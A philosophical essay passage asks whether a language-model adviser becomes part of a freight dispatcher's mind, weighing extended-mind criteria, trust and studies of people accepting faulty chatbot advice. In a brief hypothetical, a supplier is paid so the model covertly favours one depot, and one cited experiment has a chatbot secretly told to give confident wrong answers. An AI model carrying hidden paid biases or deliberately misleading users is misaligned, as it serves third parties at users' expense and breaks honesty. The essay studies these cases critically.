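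This memory has some properties that neither pilot has. A correctly set bug is much less likely than a person to lose its value during an interruption, so the crew can do the calculation in a quiet period and use the result in a busy one. The card also records an earlier decision about the aircraft's weight, which either pilot can check against the weight display a few inches away. Even if one pilot forgot every number, the card and two sets of bugs would still hold them. But all of this depends on knowledge and skills that only the pilots have, such as knowing what each bug means and seeing the dial as a set of named regions.

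Pilots also find uses that nobody planned. Another bug, which is orange, marks the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so the aircraft is within five knots of the target whenever the needle points to any part of the base. An engineer who wrote the specifications for the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that they did not give a width for the base.

Whether all this amounts to memory in the literal sense is another matter. As Blomberg reports, Adams and Aizawa accept that such systems compute but hold that, as a matter of fact, only brains think. Rupert sees no explanatory benefit in calling the systems cognitive. (Blomberg also argues that Hutchins's approach treats them as having a form of agency, which is a further claim.)

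There is some evidence that studying the whole cockpit has practical benefits. Designers of later cockpits replaced the round speed dial with a "tape", a digital strip that displayed the same speed. Hollan and colleagues report that this inadvertently removed the features pilots relied on, because pilots seldom think of speed as a number and instead look at where the needle is relative to the places that matter. Designers who considered only what information pilots needed would have thought the tape just as good. The Boeing 737-700 went back to a digital copy of the old dial. This doesn't prove that the cockpit has a mind, because a supporter of the embedded view could trace the same representations and give designers the same advice while maintaining that only the pilots remember anything.

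The study also has more detail on how the procedure works than on how reliable it is. Hutchins built his deliberately simplified account around an airline's operations manual. He never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, but he acknowledges that it sometimes happens and that the results can make headlines.

### When more talk makes a group worse

On the ship and in the cockpit, people catch errors by talking to one another, but Hutchins's computer simulations suggest that more communication does not always help.

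Hutchins simulated communities of connectionist networks. Each network consists of simple units that strengthen or weaken one another's activity until a stable pattern emerges, which in his simulations represented an interpretation of a situation. According to passages from his book reproduced in the blog post *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), an isolated network's constraints (which ideas support or exclude one another), the evidence it receives and its initial pattern of activity determine which interpretation it reaches. Even alone, each network showed confirmation bias, a tendency to stick to an interpretation despite evidence against it.

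Hutchins then let the networks influence one another and restarted the community repeatedly, increasing their persuasiveness each time. At higher settings, groups of networks converged quickly on different interpretations and then responded only a little to further evidence, so a group that converged on the wrong interpretation would probably stay there. When communication was weaker, networks with different constraints, evidence or starting points tended to reach different interpretations, and the community explored more possibilities.

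Timing should matter for the same reason. Networks that influence one another from the start have little chance to diverge. If they settle separately first, they can bring different interpretations to a later exchange, but that exchange might come too late, when each network's interpretation has become hard to change.

These networks are far simpler than sailors, so the simulations show what could happen in a group but not how often it does. Hutchins says that communication in a real human community could "perhaps" be rich enough to cause this problem. He cites a 1982 study by Buckhout, in which groups of witnesses described a suspect they had all seen. The group descriptions were more complete than individual ones but contained significantly more false details. The study shows that groups can add errors, but not that they do so by the mechanism in the simulations.

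The result matters when several people consult the same adviser. If three dispatchers in one office each think about a closed motorway before discussing it, they may come up with three different plans. If all three first ask the same language model, they may agree quickly, but their agreement will be poor evidence that the plan is right.

### Tracing an error through the dispatch office

Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, distinguishes distributed cognition from the extended mind thesis. The thesis concerns only thinking that crosses the usual boundary of the mind, and it takes the organism or its brain as the centre. Distributed cognition is a way of looking at all thinking, including what happens among the parts of a single brain, and it does not assume a centre in advance. Researchers find a system's centres and boundaries by looking at how densely information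 flows between its parts. Some systems have one clear centre, others have several, and some have none.

Hutchins accepts that no experiment could prove or refute distributed cognition, because it is a perspective. Researchers can test particular hypotheses within it, and he counts the extended mind thesis among these. His study of the *Palau* therefore cannot be cited as proof that a person and an adviser are one cognitive system, but it does offer a way to find out how information moves between them.

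Most of the information flows among the dispatcher, the drivers and the load board when the dispatcher asks the model only about one unusual closure, but the densest exchange is with the model when the dispatcher asks about every load. Even then, the dispatcher may not be the centre in any interesting sense, because someone who types in drivers' reports and reads out the answers without checking them is doing much the same job as a bearing taker reporting by telephone.

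Suppose the model recommends sending the second driver to the depot, which is an hour away, but that driver has only 40 minutes of legal driving time left. The office's records show this, but the dispatcher forgets to type it in. The error is now in the system, and the model can't check the records. It might ask about driving time or state an assumption, which would give the dispatcher a chance to notice the omission. Otherwise, it produces a plan that makes sense given the information it has.

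The dispatcher who checks each answer against the drivers' remaining hours will catch the mistake at this point. The dispatcher who rarely uses the model might also catch it, if experience gives them reason to doubt the answer. The dispatcher who never checks has access to the records and knows the rules, but ignores both and passes the plan on. The next chance to catch the mistake comes when the second driver answers the telephone. That driver knows how much driving time is left and has a strong reason to care, but hears only an instruction, possibly after the dispatcher has already told the other driver to head for the depot. If the second driver assumes that the office has checked, the plan will go ahead with the mistake in it.

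Asking the model the same question three times would not provide the independent checks that bearings on three landmarks do, because all three answers would depend on the same incomplete description. Looking at the drivers' records is more like taking another bearing, because they reach the dispatcher by a different route.

An error in the model's own reasoning would be harder to trace. Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice navigator whose ship was already west of the harbour at noon. Someone asked how much farther west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice marked off four hours' travel from the harbour entrance, leaving no time for the return. A more experienced sailor could see the marks on the chart and knew the job well enough to work out what the novice was thinking. The dispatcher may see only a finished plan and has never done the model's job, whereas the plotter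 had previously worked as a bearing taker. Asking for the intermediate steps would help if the dispatcher could check them.

Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the team for errors and does none of the calculations. Seifert and Hutchins note that this occupies someone who could have helped to prevent errors. The freight company could similarly have a colleague listen to the calls and watch the load board without consulting the model. On Hutchins's approach, this colleague would be part of the system that plans the trailer swap, although nobody would say that the colleague was part of the dispatcher's mind.

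## How closely must a person and an adviser be coupled?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that Clark's view has the absurd result that a pencil thinks when a mathematician does sums with it, because he counts an object as part of a mind if a person interacts with it in the right way. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Nerves interact with the muscles they control, but they are not parts of those muscles. Similarly, someone could carry a rock everywhere, use it constantly and trust it completely, and it still wouldn't be part of their memory. By the same argument, the model isn't part of a dispatcher's mind, even if the dispatcher asks it about every load and obeys every answer.

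In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark responds to the objection that coupling a pencil to a thinker doesn't make the pencil think. He claims that the right coupling makes something part of a thinker, not that it makes the thing a thinker. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think that it sees a spiral, and connecting it to the monkey doesn't make it think so, but it is still part of the system that sees.

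He adds that Adams and Aizawa need coupling too. They hold that a thing's own nature decides whether it can be part of a mind. But even if its nature is suitable, something has to determine which mind it belongs to, and it is hard to see what could do that except some kind of coupling. This matters especially for a language model, since the same model may be answering thousands of people at once.

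### Does a language model have content of its own?

Adams and Aizawa's second argument is that thinking must involve at least some "nonderived" content, which the conventional words in Otto's notebook lack. They also think brains and tools process information on different principles. They present all this as an empirical claim about present-day people and tools, and allow that it could change.

Clark answers that Otto's own understanding supplies the missing kind of meaning. His answer relies on the general point that a whole can need a property that some of its parts lack. For example, a moral agent must be able to reason about the good of others, but no one expects every part of the agent to do so. *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010) objects that Adams and Aizawa have no theory of how mental states get their content, so their test depends on something they can't explain.

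The test is much less effective against a language model than against a notebook. The words on the dispatcher's screen have conventional meanings, as Otto's notes do, but the meaning of the internal states that produced them, if those states have any, is not obviously conventional. Adams and Aizawa explain why convention can't fix the content of brain states. A community can agree that a yellow flag means surrender because everyone can pick out the flag, but people can't pick out a particular pattern of firing neurons and agree on what it will mean. The same goes for a language model's internal patterns, which come from training, so researchers have to investigate afterwards what they represent.

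Adams and Aizawa's defence of mental images, if it works, also helps answer the objection that the model borrows all its meaning from the people who wrote its training text. They were answering a very similar argument about mental images of diagrams. They point out that there would be no mental images of cars if the car had not been invented, but that this historical fact doesn't show that the images get their content from a convention. Their reply doesn't prove that the model's states represent anything. A theory of content might, for example, require direct causal contact with motorways, which a model trained on text lacks.

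Their evidence about tools is out of date. They listed DVD players, cell phones, watches and other devices, and noted that the brain can process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive a car, while the devices cannot. Machines can now do all three. A language model may still produce sentences very differently from a brain, so the claim that brains and tools work on different principles could be true, but a difference in ability no longer supports it.

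None of this answers the charge of fallacy. Two people in conversation both have content of their own and influence each other, yet they remain two people. If the model has content of its own, it could be part of a larger thinking system, but it could equally be a separate one. Whether it forms one system with the dispatcher depends on how they are coupled.

### Rupert's measure

Rupert's embedded view offers a simpler description, in which the dispatcher does the thinking and the model is a tool. It may be impossible to understand the dispatcher's decisions without mentioning the model, but that doesn't make the model part of the dispatcher's thinking. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, he draws an analogy with Germany's invasion of Poland. A historian needs to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand the invasion fully, but that economy was not part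 of the invasion.

Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, develops this into a two-part argument. First, psychologists have found stable patterns in how individuals think across many materials and experimental conditions, and the best explanation is that each person has at least one integrated cognitive system inside the skin. Second, this system and its interactions with outside objects are enough to explain the cases that defenders of the extended mind cite. Those defenders must include the inner system in their own explanations anyway, so adding a second, larger system explains nothing more.

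Rupert accepts that this argument has a limit. If researchers can say what makes the inner system a single system, then anything else that meets the same standard is also a cognitive system, even if part of it lies outside the body. By his own standard, set out in *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind* (2009), a cognitive system is an integrated set of mechanisms that "contribute causally and distinctively" to cognition. For each kind of cognitive phenomenon that a mechanism helps to produce, the mechanism has a probability of being used given each other mechanism in the set, and "a conditional probability of its use relative to each subset thereof". Rupert offered these probabilities as a way to diagnose integration, and left open whether integration consists in them.

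The 2019 version of the procedure works as follows:

1. List the mechanisms that have made a distinctive contribution to any of a person's intelligent behaviour, and form every possible group of two or more.
2. Divide each group into two parts, A and B, in every possible way. For each kind of behaviour, find P(A | B), the probability that everything in A contributes given that everything in B does.
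3. Rank all these probabilities and look for a natural gap between the high ones and the low ones.
4. Count how often each mechanism appears in the entries above the gap.
5. Look for a second gap, between mechanisms that appear often and mechanisms that appear rarely. Those that appear often make up the cognitive system.

Rupert calculates that four mechanisms and one kind of behaviour give fifty entries. In general, n mechanisms give 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1, because each mechanism can go into A, B or neither, and A and B must each contain at least one. Ten mechanisms give 57,002 entries, so the full procedure is impractical for a real person.

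To keep the problem manageable, suppose that each of the three dispatchers assigns 100 loads and that only three things can contribute: the dispatcher's working memory, which holds the load's details; the dispatcher's own weighing of the options; and the model. Working memory contributes to every assignment. One dispatcher weighs the options for all 100 loads and consults the model only once. The dispatcher who checks also weighs the options for all 100, and asks the model about 80. The dispatcher who never checks asks the model about all 100 and happens to weigh the options for one.

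| Probability that this contributes | Single consultation | Daily use with checking | Constant use without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, given working memory | 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Model, given own weighing | 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Own weighing, given working memory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Own weighing, given model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, given model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
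| Working memory, given own weighing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The full procedure would add six entries that involve all three contributors at once. They follow the same pattern.)

For the dispatcher who asked once, the two entries "given model" are 1.00, but they are based on a single afternoon. Rupert illustrates this problem with the band Yes. He has seen them twice, both times with the singer Jon Anderson, so his probability of seeing Anderson given a Yes concert is 1. He suggests leaving out probabilities based on so few cases. Without those two entries, the model no longer appears above the gap, and the system consists only of the dispatcher's own two abilities.

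For the dispatcher who never checks, the same correction removes the two entries "given own weighing". Working memory and the model now belong together, and the dispatcher's own weighing of the options is left out. For the dispatcher who checks, the result depends on whether the natural gap falls above or below 0.80, and three contributors are too few to settle that.

But assigning loads is only one kind of behaviour. The dispatcher also weighs options when buying a car, playing cards or settling an argument, and the freight model contributes to none of these. Over a whole life, the dispatcher's own weighing would appear above the gap many times and the model only a few. Rupert's measure therefore tends to exclude special-purpose tools, however heavily people rely on them, and would probably exclude the freight model even for the dispatcher who always obeys it. He allows that a tool could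 pass if it contributed to many kinds of behaviour in changing combinations with other mechanisms, and suggests that an iPhone might. A general assistant that the dispatcher used at work, at home and on holiday would be a better candidate than the phone. Rupert has since used the same measure as a theory of the cognitive self, so a tool that passed would count as part of its user's self.

Rupert's treatment of light raises a further difficulty for a model that runs in a data centre. Light contributes to everything people do by sight, but he excludes it from the cognitive system because such a system consists of particular mechanisms that last, and no particular photon contributes more than once. If different computers produce the dispatcher's answers on different days, it is unclear whether the answers come from one lasting mechanism or a series of short-lived ones.

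De Brigard (2018), in *Dynamic Cognitive Systems*, objects that Rupert's account can't capture how brains change with age while people keep performing the same tasks equally well. Rupert replies that a mechanism that falls out of use will probably soon lose its place in the system, because it appears in fewer of the high entries (12 instead of 24 in his example). He also amends the account to consider which mechanisms would contribute in realistic situations, not only which ones have contributed. On the amended account, if the dispatcher who has asked the model once would turn to it whenever a motorway closed, the single consultation understates how closely the two are coupled.

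Rupert argues that successful psychology presupposes systems that persist for a certain time, and that systems made of people and their tools don't last long enough. Wilson, in a review also titled *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, replies that each cognitive system may have a suitable lifespan, but the same lifespan need not suit them all. Assuming that extended systems are too short-lived also means assuming part of what Rupert needs to prove. Wilson and Clark sort extended systems into one-off, repeatable and semi-permanent ones, and the three dispatchers could illustrate one kind each. Wilson concedes that Rupert may be right to reject the one-off kind.

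### Mutual influence

Two mechanisms can score highly on Rupert's measure without ever affecting each other. He compares them to two people who tend to give to the same charity although neither influences the other. By contrast, Palermos (2013) argues in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension* that a person and an outside resource form an extended cognitive system if and only if they continuously influence each other.

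The idea comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change over time. Let x be the state of the adviser and y the state of the person. In a one-way pair, the adviser affects the person but not the reverse:

dx/dt = f(x)
dy/dt = g(x, y)

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. It depends only on x, so one can work out everything the adviser will do without knowing anything about the person, and then use the result to work out what the person will do. In a two-way pair, this is no longer possible:

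dx/dt = f(x, y)
dy/dt = g(x, y)

Each rate now depends on both states, so in general one has to solve the two equations together. The pair can also do things that neither part does alone. Suppose that dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. Both quantities then rise and fall in a regular cycle, a quarter of a cycle apart. If y stops influencing x, so that dx/dt = 0, then x stays where it is and y moves steadily in one direction for ever. The cycle was a property of the pair. (Palermos has more complicated, non-linear relations in mind, but this simple pair is enough to show why the loop matters.)

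A single question to an oracle is close to the one-way case. The dispatcher's description of the accident sets the model's starting state, but the model then works out its answer without further influence from the dispatcher. The answer changes what the dispatcher thinks and does, but those changes don't affect the model.

In a running conversation, the dispatcher might object that the second driver has only 40 minutes of legal driving time left. The model's next answer depends on that objection, and the dispatcher's next question depends on the answer. This is closer to the two-way case, although the two sides take turns rather than influencing each other continuously. The exchange usually changes the text the model responds to, not what it learned in training. If the dispatcher starts a new conversation for every load, the influence doesn't build up from one load to the next.

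A dispatcher who argues with the model has more influence on it than one who never checks, and so by this criterion is at least as closely coupled to it. The dispatcher who never checks does complete a loop by typing in what happened, but mostly passes on other people's reports.

A thermostat and a room pass too. Let T be the temperature of the room and h the output of a heater that the thermostat turns up or down smoothly:

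dT/dt = −a(T − outside temperature) + b·h
dh/dt = c(target temperature − T)

The heat and the temperature affect each other, so they form a two-way system, but no one thinks that system has a mind. A defender can answer that the criterion of mutual influence is for extending a system that already thinks, so at least one part must be a thinker. Wilson makes a related point, that an extended system inherits whatever makes the system in the head mental. But a tennis player and an opponent are both thinkers and influence each other throughout a rally, so by this criterion they would form a single cognitive system even though each is trying to defeat the other.

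Loops may still weaken the charge of fallacy. Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, argues that causes running continuously in both directions can be part of a cognitive process as well as influence it. *Diachronic Constitution* defends the same idea for complex dynamical systems in general. If this is right, Adams and Aizawa cannot always separate what interacts with a system from what belongs to it. But as the thermostat shows, establishing that two things form one system does not establish that the system thinks.

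### Changing the part and changing the whole

Philosophers who study mechanisms use a different test, called mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for an activity if changing the component changes the activity, and changing the activity changes what the component does. The hippocampus passes this test for forming new memories, because damaging it impairs people's ability to form them, and giving people something to memorise changes what the hippocampus does.

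The model also passes the test when the activity is planning the trailer swap. Telling it falsely that the depot is closed changes the plan, and requiring the load to arrive by six o'clock changes the work the model does. The office's electricity supply passes only half the test, because cutting it off stops the planning but planning a harder load barely affects the supply. The telephone isn't part of the planning either, though it is part of carrying out the plan.

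The test's result depends on which activity one chooses to explain. Miłkowski and colleagues point out that a mechanism is always a mechanism of some phenomenon. To explain how scissors cut a rope, one describes the blades, the handles and the screw that joins them, because those produce the cut. If the phenomenon is planning by the dispatcher and the model together, the model must be a component. A supporter of the embedded view can instead choose the dispatcher's decision and treat the model's answer as an input to it. The test helps identify the components once people agree on what to explain, but it can't settle a disagreement about that choice.

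Kirchhoff argues that the test is inadequate if it looks for dependence between a whole and its parts at a single moment, and prefers to read it as a test for continuous causation in both directions. This reading brings it close to Palermos's criterion. Smart's *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* (2022) takes up the wider project of explaining extended cognition through mechanisms that cross the boundary between a person and their surroundings.

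### Eight dimensions

In *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, Heersmink (2014) thinks it unhelpful to sort every case as either embedded or extended. He proposes eight dimensions that vary by degree, and holds that a person and an artefact are more closely integrated the higher they score. Each dimension describes the relation between the two, so the same model can score differently with different users. He doesn't claim that the list is complete, or that the dimensions are equally important in every case.

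The first dimension is information flow. A clock, a road sign or a printed map only gives information to its user. In other cases information flows both ways, and in the most interactive ones each step by the person prompts a change in the artefact, which prompts the person's next step. Reliability is how dependable the relation is, and durability is how long it lasts. Trust is also a dimension here, so it comes in degrees.

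Procedural transparency is how little attention the person needs to operate the artefact, while informational transparency is how easily the person can understand the information it provides. Individualisation is how far the artefact and its user have become fitted to each other. Transformation is how much using the artefact has changed the person's abilities.

Heersmink's dimensions give roughly these scores for the dispatchers:

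| Dimension | Single consultation | Daily use with checking | Constant use without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Low | High | High |
| Reliability | Low | High | High |
| Durability | Low | High | High |
| Trust | Unclear | Medium | High |
| Procedural transparency | Low | High | High |
| Informational transparency | High | High | High |
| Individualisation | Low | Medium | Medium |
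| Transformation | Low | Medium | Probably high |

Some of these scores are debatable. The score for information flow with checking assumes that the dispatcher tells the model about problems with its answers. Informational transparency is high for everyone because the answers are in plain language, but a dispatcher can understand every word of a plan without understanding why it is a good one. Individualisation depends on whether the model keeps a record of earlier conversations. The high transformation score for the dispatcher who never checks may well reflect a loss, since someone who no longer weighs the options may get worse at it.

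Adding up the scores in the table would mean little without some way of deciding how many points of durability are worth one point of trust. But the scores clearly separate the single consultation from the two kinds of regular use. The two kinds of regular use score much more alike, and trust is one of the few dimensions on which they differ.

### What it costs to avoid cognitive bloat

Markič (2017), in *Extended Cognition*, names the coupling-constitution fallacy and cognitive bloat as the two main obstacles for the extended mind. Someone can answer the charge of fallacy by saying that the right sort of coupling is enough to make a thing part of the mind. But if the standard for coupling is too low, the result is cognitive bloat, where almost everything a person uses counts as part of the mind.

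Clark wrote early on that a theory would have little value if it implied that he knew every fact in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* just because he had bought it and kept it in his garage. In *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Smart (2017) considers the same problem when the encyclopaedia is online. Otto's notebook contains its information, so whoever has the notebook has the information. A smartphone mostly provides access to information stored elsewhere, and may be nearly useless without a connection, so access is what matters. But if easy access were enough for knowledge, anyone with a connection would know vastly more than any encyclopaedia holds. Smart calls this problem "network-extended cognitive bloat".

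Adams and Aizawa's requirement of nonderived content rules out the encyclopaedia, the web page and Otto's notebook as parts of a person's mind. But it relies on a theory of content that nobody has yet worked out, and it may not rule out a language model.

Rupert's measure excludes the encyclopaedia because its owner never uses it, and most tools because they do only one job. The second exclusion is hard to accept in some cases. A navigator might use the same plotting tool every working day for thirty years and think with it more fluently than in words, yet it would still count as an outside aid. The measure most readily includes general-purpose assistants, which are the kind that worry people who think about bloat.

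Palermos claims that requiring continuous mutual influence avoids both the fallacy and bloat, and accepts that it excludes shopping lists and directory services. This criterion also solves the problem of unasked questions, because an answer the model has never given hasn't influenced anyone. But Otto's notebook, like a shopping list, doesn't respond to him when he reads it, so the criterion seems to exclude the best-known example of an extended mind. It may also include every absorbing conversation with a stranger.

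Mutual manipulability limits cognitive bloat by tying every component to some activity, which excludes the encyclopaedia in the garage. But it also produces many overlapping mechanisms, with no single boundary around the dispatcher's mind. Heersmink avoids this problem by not setting a score at which a tool becomes part of a mind.

The criteria that promise a sharp line have trouble keeping it sharp. Consider a pair in which the person's influence on the adviser has an adjustable strength, ε:

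dx/dt = f(x) + ε·h(x, y)

The pair is one-way if ε is zero and two-way if ε is even slightly above zero, although the person's influence may then be too small to notice. Anyone who applies Palermos's criterion has to either count such a pair as one system or decide how much influence is enough. Rupert expects a natural gap between mechanisms inside and outside the system, but he allows that there could be several gaps, with some causes in between. He would reserve the most interesting version of the extended mind for causes in the most tightly integrated group.

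So being "one system" is probably a matter of degree, at least for the coupling these criteria describe. The dispatcher who asks once scores low on almost all of them. The dispatcher who checks every day scores in the middle or higher, depending on how much weight one gives to argument, trust and use outside work. Some purposes still require a yes or no. For example, a company that has to decide whether to assess the dispatcher and the model separately or together must choose the threshold itself.

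## What does the trust condition require, and should an AI adviser meet it?

The extended mind thesis and the answer-only safety proposal conflict on trust. If a dispatcher accepts the model's answers without checking them, the thesis counts that in favour of treating the model as part of the dispatcher's mind. But the company put a person between the model and the trucks to stop bad plans, and a dispatcher who never checks the answers won't stop any.

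### Relying, judging and not questioning

People use "trust" to mean at least three things. One is relying on a source, which is acting in a way that will turn out badly if the source is wrong. Another is judging from evidence that the source is reliable. The third is no longer asking whether the source is right.

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes being hit head-on by a driver who lost control on a narrow country road. Afterwards Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before, and would have given the same estimate of how considerate the average driver was, but could no longer drive without worrying about them. The accident took away Nguyen's settled state of mind without changing the reliance or the judgement.

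Nguyen calls that state the unquestioning attitude. To trust a source on some subject, in this sense, is to have an attitude of not questioning what it delivers on that subject. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept each item at once, and also to turn aside doubts about accepting it. Both dispositions come in degrees, and strong enough evidence can overcome them. To distrust a source is to actively question it. Between trust and distrust is a neutral state, in which someone isn't worrying but would start worrying at the first sign of trouble. Nguyen trusts the pavement, distrusts icy ground and is neutral about the average hiking path.

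Clark and Chalmers's condition requires the unquestioning attitude, so a good record is not enough to meet it. Nguyen gives the example of novice climbers who know that modern ropes don't break in normal use but still can't stop worrying about the rope halfway up a wall. One training method has them jump off from slightly higher each time until falling bores them. A source can also meet the condition without any record, as a parent does when a toddler eats whatever is on the spoon. So the dispatcher who checks every answer may have excellent evidence that the model is reliable and still not trust it in the required sense. The dispatcher who never checks may trust it completely without any evidence.

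This attitude is useful because nobody has enough attention to question everything. People constantly build on conclusions whose reasons they have forgotten. Someone who worked out last week that a bridge is too low for the trailers remembers the conclusion and plans around it. Nguyen argues that accepting another person's word on trust works the same way, and that it brings the source into one's own agency. For example, when one member of a close-knit army unit shouts "Duck!", the others duck. This would also explain why people feel betrayed when their memory fails or their steering suddenly stops working, since they had treated these as parts of themselves, but are merely annoyed when a bookshelf collapses.

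The account fits the extended mind thesis well but doesn't prove it. Nguyen says that the argument needs only the weaker claim that people can experience outside things as integrated into how they think and act, which a supporter of the embedded view can accept. Feeling betrayed by a car shows how the driver was treating the car, but the driver could have been treating it as something it is not.

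Trust in an AI adviser can wait for evidence, because a dispatcher consulting the model for the first time already has maps, records and colleagues to test it against. Some other trust may not be able to wait. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) draws on Wittgenstein to describe a basic trust in people, objects and one's own senses that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. A child who had to verify its eyesight before using it, for example, could never start.

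### Who else can write in the notebook?

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects to the extended mind thesis because outside resources lie in a space that people share, and some of those people gain by deceiving others. Anyone who picks up Otto's notebook can change the museum's address, but nobody can do the same to Inga's memory. Outside information therefore calls for a vigilance that memory doesn't. If Sterelny is right, Otto's automatic endorsement of his notebook's entries is either reckless or safe only because he keeps the notebook in his pocket.

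Memory is also open to outside influence, since other people's suggestions can change what someone remembers. The difference is one of degree, but an AI adviser is especially exposed. The dispatcher didn't write what the model learned and can't inspect it, and the supplier can replace the model overnight.

Nguyen gives the example of a shopping list that creates the same exposure. He and his spouse keep the list in an online document, and whichever of them is in the shop buys everything on it without asking who added what. Since Google stores the document, trusting the list also gives Google the power to add or delete items. The more complex a trusted resource is, the more ways there are to change it without the user noticing. Nguyen therefore proposes a new kind of gullibility, which is being too quick to build new technology into one's own thinking, whether or not one believes every stranger.

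Philosophers call outside supports for thinking "scaffolding". Timms and Spurrett call the worst case "hostile scaffolding", which serves another party at its user's expense. Their examples include electronic gambling machines, which exploit the same abilities that let people benefit from helpful tools.

A dispatcher could encounter hostile scaffolding even if every plan the model recommends works. Suppose the depot's owner pays the model's supplier to have the model recommend that depot whenever it is a plausible choice. The trailer swap works and the load arrives cold and on time, but the company pays a higher fee than the next depot would have charged. A dispatcher who looks only at arrivals will judge the model reliable, and will be right about arrivals. To find the problem, someone has to ask whose interests the recommendation serves, and a dispatcher with an unquestioning attitude toward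 the model does not ask that kind of question.

### When a tool goes unnoticed

Skilled users often stop noticing their tools, as when a carpenter attends to the nail rather than the hammer. Some defenders of the extended mind treat this "transparent" use as a requirement for a tool to become part of someone's mind, and interface designers often aim for it too. Michael Wheeler argues that smart technology should make people reconsider that aim. An unnoticed hammer does only what the carpenter's arm makes it do, but an unnoticed AI system may be selecting and ranking options that its user never sees. If transparent use is a requirement, though, a design that keeps the adviser noticeable also prevents it from becoming part of the user's mind.

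Andrada, Clowes and Smart point out that "transparency" has two senses in this debate. People see *through* a tool when they don't notice it, and they see *into* a tool when they can find out how it works. Someone who calls for transparent AI usually wants to see into it. The two can conflict, since a dispatcher who is studying the reasons for a plan is paying attention to the model and not only to the road. But they don't always conflict, because people can do each at different times. Drivers mostly ignore the steering and pay attention to it when the car pulls to one side.

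It also matters what the user stops noticing. Typing without thinking about the keys, an ease of operation that Heersmink calls procedural transparency, removes no safeguard. Problems start when the user accepts the content of the answer with as little attention.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark holds that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems out of biological and non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how they see both the threats and the promises of AI. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks that unaided thought is the natural state and every tool a loss. However, it doesn't settle how much a dispatcher should question this particular tool. People are naturally social too, but they still have to learn whom to believe. Clark's earlier remark that people normally scrutinise one another's opinions is more useful here, because a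 plan from an adviser is more like an opinion than like an entry in one's own diary.

### What people do with a wrong answer

Whether people can be relied on to check is an empirical question. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments on "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as a sum, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

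Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It always added a short, confident explanation.

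The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 worked without the chatbot. Those who had it consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants with the chatbot got 71.0% of the questions right where it was accurate and 31.5% where it was faulty, compared with 45.8% for those without it. They were also more confident, averaging 77% against 65%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

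In the second experiment, with 485 participants, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how well people told good advice from bad. To encourage checking, the third experiment, with 450 participants, gave some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones. Checking can therefore improve considerably, though these participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

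Participants followed four in five of the chatbot's wrong answers, but this figure overstates the chatbot's effect. Its wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway. Participants got 54.2% of the questions wrong without a chatbot and 68.5% wrong with a faulty one available. The faulty advice therefore added about 14 percentage points of error, and many of those who followed it would probably have made the same mistake alone. Shaw and Nave count every case of following a wrong answer as "surrender", including any in which the person thought hard and was persuaded.

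Accepting the advice could also be a reasonable policy. If people behaved as they did in the first experiment, the chatbot would raise their overall accuracy if it was right more than about 36% of the time, since 71.0 × 0.36 + 31.5 × 0.64 is roughly 45.8. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. In an interview for PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". The experiments used one kind of puzzle in a single session, and participants had little to lose.

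Trust is a less certain explanation for the results. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI followed more of the faulty advice, but this is a correlation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accurate answers were rewarded. It leaves three explanations open. People may trust the AI system, having an answer at hand may make committing to one seem easier, or fluent wording may suppress the doubt that would normally make them pause. If either of the last two is right, a dispatcher could let bad plans through without trusting the model at all.

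### Deference in real conversations

People often ask AI systems questions that, unlike laboratory puzzles, have no answer anyone can mark right or wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For actions, they looked for users who handed value-laden decisions to Claude.

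A small language model discarded conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

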